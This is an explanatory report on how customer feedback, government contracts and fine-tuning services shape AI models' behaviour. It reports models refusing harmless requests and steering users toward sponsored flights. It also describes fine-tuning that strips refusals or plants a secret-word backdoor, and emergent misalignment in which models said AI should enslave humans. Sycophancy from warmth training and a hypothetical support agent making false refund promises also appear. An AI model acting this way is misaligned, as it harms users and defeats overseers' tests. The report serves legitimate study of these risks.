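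Anthropic was already trying to reduce refusals in its general models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused harmless requests. XSTest, a public test, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Claude 2.1 refused about 35% of them and Claude 3 Opus about 9%. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Three months later, it reported in the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that both models refused well under 1% of harmless test requests and responded safely to roughly 98–99% of harmful ones. These results come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

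A developer can reduce needless refusals by making the model readier to answer everything, or by making it better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Only the first necessarily makes the model less safe. The Claude 4 figures suggest that much of the reduction came from the second, although Anthropic wrote and graded those tests itself. Other developers' results are more mixed. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 both handled some harmful requests worse than their predecessors did.

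Customer complaints put much more pressure on developers to reduce needless refusals than to reduce harmful answers. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Cutting the refusal rate on the harmless ones from 10% to 1% prevents about 90,000 needless refusals. If the same change raises the model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 4%, it produces 20 more harmful answers, and the people who get them won't complain. A developer that relied on complaints alone would see a large improvement and miss the added harm, so it needs a separate test for harmful requests.

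The drop in refusals is good evidence that the general model's dispositions changed, but weaker evidence that businesses caused the change. Consumers disliked the refusals too, and a more capable model should be better at working out what someone means. Anthropic hasn't published the complaints it received, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### Accuracy, obedience and flattery

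OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released to developers in April 2025, is a clearer case of customers' requests becoming a target. OpenAI built an internal test of how well models follow instructions, and said it chose the categories based on what developers told it mattered to them. The model had to keep to a format, avoid things it had been told not to do, carry out steps in order, include required content and, when instructed to, answer "I don't know" if the information wasn't available. GPT-4.1 scored 49% on the hard version of the test, and GPT-4o scored 29%.

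Some customers also tested GPT-4.1 before its release. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, found that the model scored 60% higher than GPT-4o on the company's internal benchmark. Thomson Reuters reported that its legal assistant was 17% more accurate with GPT-4.1 when reviewing several documents at once. Early testers noticed that the model took instructions more literally, and OpenAI advised developers to spell out what they wanted.

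These claims come only from OpenAI. It published neither the test nor the feedback behind it, and a launch announcement is unlikely to quote a disappointed tester. Still, what OpenAI chose to promote is informative, because nearly every category of its test rewards following instructions and none rewards praising the user.

Other evidence supports this. Alibaba's engineers, for example, rarely complained about their coding assistant's manner. A firm that acts on a wrong answer may lose money, so it gains little from flattery. But some businesses sell flattery, or something close to it. The operator of a companion app earns more when its users feel good, and might well ask a developer for a warmer model.

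Firms probably push models towards obedience even more than accuracy, because every operator needs a model that follows its instructions, while the kind of accuracy it needs varies from one business to the next. No published study compares the two pressures directly. For most tasks they are compatible, since a legal assistant that follows instructions to cite only the supplied documents will also make fewer mistakes. But they conflict when the operator would rather the user didn't know something.

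Customers can also use their own tests to decide whether to adopt a new version. Before the military used a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud providers tested it on prompts that resembled real work, and compared the results with those of other models and of people. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests and only responded to the military's feedback and requests. The tests gave Anthropic a commercial reason to train models that would pass. The court's order describes only the testing procedure, so outsiders cannot tell which dispositions the tests favoured.

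### Permissions instead of new weights

If a developer retrained its general model for every request, the changes made for one customer would soon undo those made for another. The maker of a children's homework app wants a model that avoids the subject of drugs, while a hospital wants one that discusses lethal doses frankly. The main alternative is to train one model to behave differently depending on what it has permission to do and who gave that permission.

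OpenAI's Model Spec labels its rules with the level of authority needed to change them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the most basic rules. A developer building on the model can change some of the others, and a user can change some defaults that the developer has left open. A homework app and a hospital can therefore get opposite behaviour from the same model by writing different system prompts.

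Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to describe and train Claude's values, has a similar arrangement. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Operators can restrict what Claude does or unlock things it wouldn't do by default, but they can't make it work against the people it is talking to. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

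This makes it possible to satisfy one client without changing the model for anyone else. But the model has to learn in training to defer to operators, and that deference becomes part of the general model all clients use. When developers meet businesses' requests for better instruction-following, the model also becomes more obedient to operators with bad intentions, unless the limits on that obedience improve at the same rate. xAI gave this explanation for why Grok 4.20 cooperated more when a system prompt encouraged misuse.

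### When the operator is selling something

Researchers have tested what models do when an operator would profit from bad advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues asked 23 leading models to help a user choose a flight. The operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

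The later study reran the experiment on ten open-source models and two of OpenAI's, and looked for things an ordinary user could type to avoid the sponsored recommendation. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 for the open-source models, and to zero for OpenAI's two. The models could evidently make the comparison already, but needed the user to ask for it.

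The flight experiment is fairly direct evidence that many general models will, by default, put an operator's mild commercial preference ahead of a user's money. In doing so, they comply with the operator without being sycophantic. The experiment is much weaker evidence that advertisers shaped the models. An operator's nudge works at run time, and the models may have learned to follow it from general training in following system prompts, which operators want for good reasons. A user who doesn't know that a sponsor is involved also has no particular reason to ask for a table.

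When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it promised to label ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Neither promise covers what the flight experiment tested, because the instruction there came from an operator using another company's model.

Anyone could check part of OpenAI's promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising. An indirect influence would be harder to detect. Advertising earns more when people spend more time with a product, which gives the developer another reason to value whatever brings them back. OpenAI said in January that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but three months earlier the "Code Orange" memo had set a target for daily users.

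### Claude Gov

Governments can ask for things that no advertiser could, including a model of their own. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for American national-security agencies, and the Department of Defense has used them since March 2025. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic said it had built them on "direct feedback from our government customers" and listed among the improvements that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

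Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes Claude Gov, a custom version of Claude fine-tuned for classified networks. According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians.

Claude Gov differs from the commercial product in more than its training. The district court's order distinguishes three layers of protection, and the following summary combines its account with Anthropic's.

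| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | General training in Anthropic's values | Further training for national-security work, with fewer refusals |
| Monitoring during use | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's full list of prohibited uses | Fewer prohibitions, but no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

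A difference in the last two rows wouldn't mean Claude Gov has different values. An analyst could get more help from it just because no filter blocked the request and the contract allowed the work. The first row is the relevant one, and the evidence for it is Anthropic's own description. Anthropic has published no refusal rates for Claude Gov. It claims the models went through the same safety testing as its others, but that doesn't establish that they got the same results.

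Even so, this is the most direct public example of a client's request changing a model's readiness to comply, because Anthropic states both the request and the change. It is very little evidence about Anthropic's general-access Claude models. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer could apply lessons from a specialised model to a general one, for example by reusing training examples about legitimate work with alarming documents, but nothing published indicates that Anthropic has done so.

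This also helps explain the CDC's trouble. The CDC, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial model and ran into its refusals, while the agencies with Claude Gov had a version adapted to their work.

### The order on "woke AI"

Procurement rules can affect more users than a request for a special version does. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that directs agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Because the order covers how developers make a model, a company that sells one model to everyone could have to change it for all its customers.

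Vought (2025) issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that December as director of the White House budget office. The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must write the principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models, which made a political preference a contractual obligation within about ten months.

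The proof required of sellers is less demanding. According to CDO Magazine, agencies can accept training summaries, evaluation scores, material for developers and a mechanism for user feedback, and the guidance instructs them not to ask for sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. A company might therefore comply by documenting what it already does. But a company that has to show buyers a neutrality score has a reason to raise it, so evaluation scores could easily become a training target.

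There are signs of movement in this direction, but they don't show what caused it. In November 2025, between the order and the guidance, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the model answers both equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Nextgov's commentary *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) argued that Claude had moved significantly closer to the neutrality the administration wanted. However, Anthropic had been training Claude to consider many perspectives since Claude 3, well before the order, and plenty of private customers also dislike a partisan chatbot. Attributing any of the change to the order would require evidence of what Anthropic altered afterwards and why.

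The order requires the opposite of sycophancy, since a truth-seeking model has to correct people who are wrong, but the buyer decides what counts as neutral. If officials treated an accurate but unwelcome answer as bias, a company that wanted the contract would have a reason to train the model not to give that answer, and the model would learn to flatter the government instead of the user. No published case documents this, but the paperwork the government accepts wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because a neutrality score depends on the choice of questions.

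### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025, when they were negotiating a contract to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

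In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

Anthropic gave a technical reason and a moral one for refusing. It argued in February that current AI systems aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and it told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for that purpose. It also objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never imagined when they wrote the law. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The designation excludes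 a supplier from sensitive military systems, and as far as Anthropic knew, the government had never before publicly used it against an American company.

Accepting the department's terms would not by itself have changed Claude. The restrictions on military use were "purely contractual", in the district court's words, and Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the department used the model. Deleting the two clauses would have left the model's weights unchanged. The order does not address whether Claude Gov would have refused to help with the two forbidden uses.

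Yet officials also objected to the model itself. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, complaining on television of a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul, its policy preferences". A new contract wouldn't address that complaint, so Anthropic would have to train Claude differently or the department would have to buy something else.

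Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026 the district court in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court found no dispute that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that a deployed model doesn't change on its own. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

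The technical findings and the appeals court's worry are easier to reconcile with each other than the verdicts are. Anthropic can't remotely sabotage a deployed model if it can't access it. But a model can still refuse an order because of how its developer trained it months earlier. The military's own testing before approval should catch many such refusals, though it can't cover every situation. The military also can't retrain Claude on its own, so it depends on Anthropic for each successor and its dispositions.

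On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree.

The dispute so far is evidence that a very large client can get a developer to loosen its contract terms, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before the talks broke down. Anthropic refused to give up the rest, and puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business. Nothing in the court's findings indicates that the general Claude model became more or less compliant as a result.

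The pressure may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A buyer that drops suppliers who object and keeps the rest selects among companies, much as an A/B test selects among versions of a model. This could reward compliance across the industry even if no company changes its position. To get details of these arrangements, The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

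Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Department of Defense expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Vincent also reports the first wide deployments of "military-tuned" versions of leading models. If a client this large can get its own version, it has less need to ask for changes to the one the public uses.

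## Fine-tuning a model for one customer

Ordinary businesses can also fine-tune a model through a commercial service. The customer supplies examples of good answers, or a grader that scores answers, and the provider trains a private variant. This gives the customer direct influence over the variant's dispositions, but not necessarily over the model everyone else uses.

### How the services work

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts with the answers it wants the model to imitate. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

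In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and the platform uses the scores as the reward signal. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security. Half the score depends on whether the model reaches the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half is a second model's rating of the explanation. If the model never succeeds at a task, training has nothing to reinforce. OpenAI recommends the method for tasks where experts would agree on the right answer.

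A provider doesn't have to store a complete new model for each customer. A common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights W and learns a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The provider can use this addition for one customer's requests and leave it out for everyone else's.

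OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped admitting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and in July it excluded organisations that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. They can use supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, all released in April 2025. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027.

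In March 2026, AWS added open-weight models from OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta to its serverless reinforcement fine-tuning service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lets customers start from an early, unfinished version of Amazon's own Nova model and mix their data with Amazon's. They can therefore influence the stages of training that usually give a model its values.

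### What the provider checks

OpenAI screens the training data automatically, then tests the finished variant in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the variant. Microsoft runs similar checks on its Azure cloud service. The fine-tuning job fails if the training data is harmful, and Microsoft evaluates the finished variant before the customer can deploy it.

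None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers sycophancy or factual accuracy. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

Customers can't always tell why a fine-tuned model failed a safety evaluation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings had once produced a model that passed but now produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem.

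### Losing refusals by accident

The case for testing a model after fine-tuning dates to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, gave it 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Training on only ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8%.

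Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on another ten examples, which contained nothing harmful but taught it to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to agree cheerfully to innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples.

The most relevant result for an honest business is that training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. This may have partly undone the model's safety training, or the thousands of helpful answers may have trained it to always help. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour lowered the rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 was no more effective.

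These figures are out of date because they describe a model from 2023, but they still show that a customer can make a model more compliant without intending to, and that screening the training data can't reliably prevent it. Testing the variant should catch accidental cases, but it is less effective against deliberate ones. Qi and colleagues also trained a variant that gave the worst kind of answer only 4.2% of the time in an ordinary test, but 63.3% when the prompt included three secret words.

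### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's values in ways that have little to do with compliance. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

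The model also changed in conversations unrelated to code. Asked eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

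In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent implied by the training data, which in the original data is to harm an unsuspecting user. A model trained to accept harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a safety test made up of such requests could miss much of the problem.

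Betley and colleagues also review experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. No honest business would upload 6,000 deliberately sabotaged answers, but one could plausibly upload bad advice without realising it. However, most of the advice datasets were at least partly artificial and much more uniformly bad than real records would be.

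### Why it spreads

One explanation is that a model contains something like a set of characters, and that training on harmful answers strengthens a bad one. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model generalises in a more ordinary way. Before harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each prompt and used it to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After training, the model tended to give more malicious answers to test prompts that were closer to that average. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for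 the models before training. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. When this moved the training data away from the format of the test questions, misalignment fell by about half on average.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict where misalignment would appear afterwards. Li and colleagues reject the persona account, partly because telling a model to be evil produced no such pattern with distance. But the two accounts may be compatible if training strengthens a bad character that appears mainly in situations like those it came from. The grading is also imprecise, since the AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

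Either account suggests that a provider should test a variant on prompts that resemble its training data. A fixed set of general questions may be too different from that data to reveal the change.

### Remedies that hide the problem

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how misleading the general questions can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the coding tasks, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

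Training on 10,000 good conversations after training on the insecure code also left some misalignment that code-like prompts could bring out. Inoculation prompting had the same limitation. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. In the experiments, it worked better when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, but it didn't remove the problem entirely.

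Conditional misalignment can affect much of a customer's use of a fine-tuned model, because the model is used in the same kind of context it was trained on. If a support agent trained on support chats misbehaves only in support chats, a general test could miss the bad behaviour, but the agent's users would see it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a partial remedy applied while the model is answering. Fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice had raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

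### Training for warmth

Businesses are much more likely to want a friendly model than an insecure one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how making a model friendlier affects its accuracy and sycophancy. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the answers in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They used LoRA for the open-weight models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, lists the dataset size as 3,667 pairs of messages.

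The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the user mentioned a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap on ordinary questions also widened, to 11.9 points, when users expressed sadness.

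Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations with blunt, neutral answers, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models became more sycophantic but refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so they would probably pass a safety test like OpenAI's.

Rewriting answers is a fairly crude way to make a model warm. A developer could instead include examples of kind but honest disagreement, or reward accuracy along with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues think either change could help but tested neither. Many businesses would use a method as simple as rewriting, so the experiment is still direct evidence about what a business might get by fine-tuning a model on friendly answers.

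### Whether a variant reaches the shared model

Fine-tuning a variant doesn't change the shared model's weights, and OpenAI excludes business data from general training by default. In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promises that a customer's data never leaves Amazon's "secure, governed environment" during the process. This promise covers where the data goes, but not every use of it there.

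The customer's preferences could still reach a later general model by other routes.

| Route | What is documented | What is only possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data shared by choice | OpenAI offers a lower price for using the variant in return | A customer's shared data changes a general model's values |
| Graders and test sets | OpenAI may use shared evaluations to inform its own | A customer's idea of a good answer becomes a general target |
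| Lessons staff carry over | Nothing specific to fine-tuning | Staff reuse a method or a target that pleased a client |
| Outputs in later training data | Experiments show that traits can pass between models this way | A customer's variant influences a general model |

Sharing is the best-documented route. A customer must agree to it before creating the fine-tuning job, and can check that OpenAI has marked the job as shared. OpenAI is closing this route along with its fine-tuning platform, and had also scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026.

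A grader could have more influence than a set of examples, because an AI company can use it to score any model's answers. If OpenAI used a bank's grader as a reward for its general model, everyone would get a model trained partly on the bank's preferences. No published case shows this happening. In the nearest parallel, OpenAI chose the categories of an internal test for GPT-4.1 based on what developers said they needed.

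Staff can apply what they learn from one client's model to the general model without moving any data. An engineer who finds that one client prefers fewer warnings may try reducing them in the general model too. This is quite plausible, particularly at a company like Cursor that is exploring models for single organisations alongside its general one. A contract that protects the client's data would do little to prevent this, and outsiders would have almost no way to detect it.

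A variant's outputs can end up in another model's training data if people publish them and a developer later collects them from the web. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code data, had it write sequences of numbers and removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned, so filtering out suspicious content isn't always enough. But the second model's fine-tuning data came from the misaligned one, whereas a single customer's outputs would be a tiny fraction of what a general model learns from.

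### A support agent trained for satisfaction

Suppose a broadband company wants its support agent to get higher satisfaction scores. It collects old chats, keeps the ones that customers rated five stars, and fine-tunes a model to imitate them.

In an example with invented numbers, customers in 1,000 of the old chats asked for refunds they weren't entitled to. The agent correctly refused 900 of them and wrongly promised refunds to the other 100. Five-star ratings came from 10% of the customers it refused (90 chats) and 80% of those it promised a refund (80 chats). The company keeps only the five-star chats, so 80 of the 170 it keeps contain false promises. A variant that copied these chats faithfully would, against the company's wishes, make false promises to 47% of such customers, up from 10%.

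The company could instead use reinforcement fine-tuning, with another model as the judge. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) mentions ready-made grader templates for subjective tasks such as "conversational quality". If the judge scored false promises higher, training could push the rate well past 47%, because the model would be trained to score highly instead of to copy a fixed set of chats. The judge could reward agreement even if its instructions didn't mention it, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric for supportiveness can have that effect.

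In the closest experiment, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. Across the 1,024 products tested, that is about five more misleading pitches from Qwen and one more from Llama. In a similar test with social-media posts, disinformation more than doubled for Qwen but fell for Llama. This is weak evidence that training on customers' approval makes a model dishonest, and the result probably depends a lot on whether the training data contains lies that customers liked.

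The broadband company's variant would probably change in other ways too. Five-star chats are likely to be warm, so the variant might agree more often with customers who misread their contracts, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest. It might also refuse less often, as Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data. Broad misalignment seems less likely, because most of the chats would be honest and helpful. If it did develop, it would be most likely to appear in support chats.

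The provider has the training data, the grader if there is one, and the results of its own safety tests. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to see the variant's conversations. None of this would reveal the false promises, because they look like true ones to anyone without the company's refund records. The variant would probably pass OpenAI's checks in all 13 categories. The company could find the problem by comparing the refunds its agent promised with the refunds it paid, but it may not check while satisfaction scores are rising.

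The next general model would inherit the habit through shared data only if several things went wrong. The company would have to share its chats or its grader, and the developer would have to choose them for training without noticing that some of the promises were false. The chats or grader would also have to influence training enough to change the model's behavior, and the tests before release would have to miss the change. Even then, the general model would be learning from the company's customers and their ratings, not from the variant's weights.

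The habit is much more likely to pass to the company's own next variant. When the provider retires the old base model, the company has to move to a new one, and it will probably train that model on recent chats. AWS lets customers fine-tune on logs of their earlier requests. If the company again kept only the five-star chats, and customers kept rating them the same way, about 88% of the kept chats with customers who weren't entitled to refunds would contain false promises. The second variant would learn from those chats, even if the new base model had never made a false promise.

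## What documents and audits can show

Anyone can show a chatbot a bad essay and see whether it flatters the writer. It is much harder to find out whether customers' use or feedback caused the flattery, because most of the evidence is inside the company that developed the chatbot.

### What an outsider would need

To trace a change in a model's values to its customers, an outsider would need to know:

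- which signals from users the developer rewarded
- how much each signal counted towards the total reward
- which users and accounts the data came from, and what the developer filtered out
- how the model compares with a matched model, trained in the same way but without those signals

The first three items suggest where to look, but only the fourth tests whether the signals changed anything.

Matched models are cheaper to make than they sound, because the developer can take one partly trained model and run the later stages of training twice without repeating the enormous first stage. Meta did roughly this with heart reactions, and Alibaba's Qwen team did it with engineers' reactions. Neither team reported a sycophancy score, so the best public examples of matched models leave the question about flattery open.

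An auditor who compares a model trained with users' ratings to one trained without them has to know how the developer removed the ratings. Suppose the ratings make up a fifth of the reward. If the developer deletes them and leaves the other rewards unchanged, the total reward is weaker relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the developer scales up the other rewards to compensate, the second model is trained harder on those.

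Changes can also have an effect only in combination. In the invented example about GPT-4o, the flattering answer ranked above the frank one only when all three changes were present. Removing any one of them would put the frank answer back in front, so a test that removed only the users' ratings would not show that the ratings alone caused the flattery. To separate the effects of the three changes, the developer would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations.

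Chance can also affect an audit's results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 5% to 6%, an auditor needs about 8,000 test conversations per model, which is affordable. However, two training runs with the same recipe can also produce slightly different models. To account for that variation, the developer would need to train each version more than once, because extra test conversations don't help.

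Comparing matched models shows the effect of training on feedback, but not the other ways commercial use shapes a model's values. If a company trained ten versions and shipped the one users liked best, an auditor needs the sycophancy scores of the nine it rejected. If a client asked for fewer refusals, the auditor needs the request and the training target that resulted from it.

### Why comparing successive versions is not enough

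Outsiders can usually only compare the old model with the new one. The developer may have changed several things between the two, so a rise in flattery could come from new data, a new grader or a different starting model.

A model's overall behavior can also shift because its users change. Suppose a model flatters people in 20% of conversations about personal problems and 2% of all others. If personal problems grow from 10% of its conversations to 30%, its overall rate of flattery rises from 3.8% to 7.4% without any change in the model. This is one reason nobody could attribute the trend in Claude's rated conversations to a single cause.

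Prompts can affect even a company's own tests. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt it used in its product, so some of the jump in the model's sycophancy score could come from the prompt rather than the weights.

Developers also sometimes find errors in scores they have already published. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its earlier model cards covered only English prompts, when they should have covered six languages. SpaceXAI corrected its honesty and self-harm results for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing them.

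OpenAI has a better method, which tests a new model on messages that users sent to an older one. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies for forbidden content and deception. Reusing the same messages removes the effect of a changing mix of users, though the older model still wrote the earlier replies in each conversation.

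When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies, the results differed from those in real use, and OpenAI calls some of these biases significant. The method could still show a large change in a disposition, but not that customers caused it, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differ in much more than feedback.

### What the developers publish

Developers say that they use customers' data but disclose very little about how. OpenAI lists among GPT-5.5's training sources "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That phrase covers a subscriber's thumbs down, a paid trainer's example answer and a researcher's experiment. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but it doesn't mention what they asked for in its account of the training.

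The card is more specific about complaints, reporting that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The card shows that OpenAI used customers' complaints to test the model, but not whether it also used them to reward the model during training.

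The table compares published documents with the list of requirements. Google's entry comes from its card for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's from its card for Claude Opus 4.5, both published in November 2025.

| Document | User data | Rewards | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 card (2025) | Information that users provide or generate | Describes a reward against sycophancy, without its weight | 0.052 and 0.040, against 0.145 for GPT-4o |
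| GPT-5.5 card (2026) | The same general sentence | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, no weights | No score in the chapters on health and hallucinations |
| Claude Opus 4.5 card (2025) | Data from users who agreed to training | Human and AI feedback, no weights | Scores from automated conversations |
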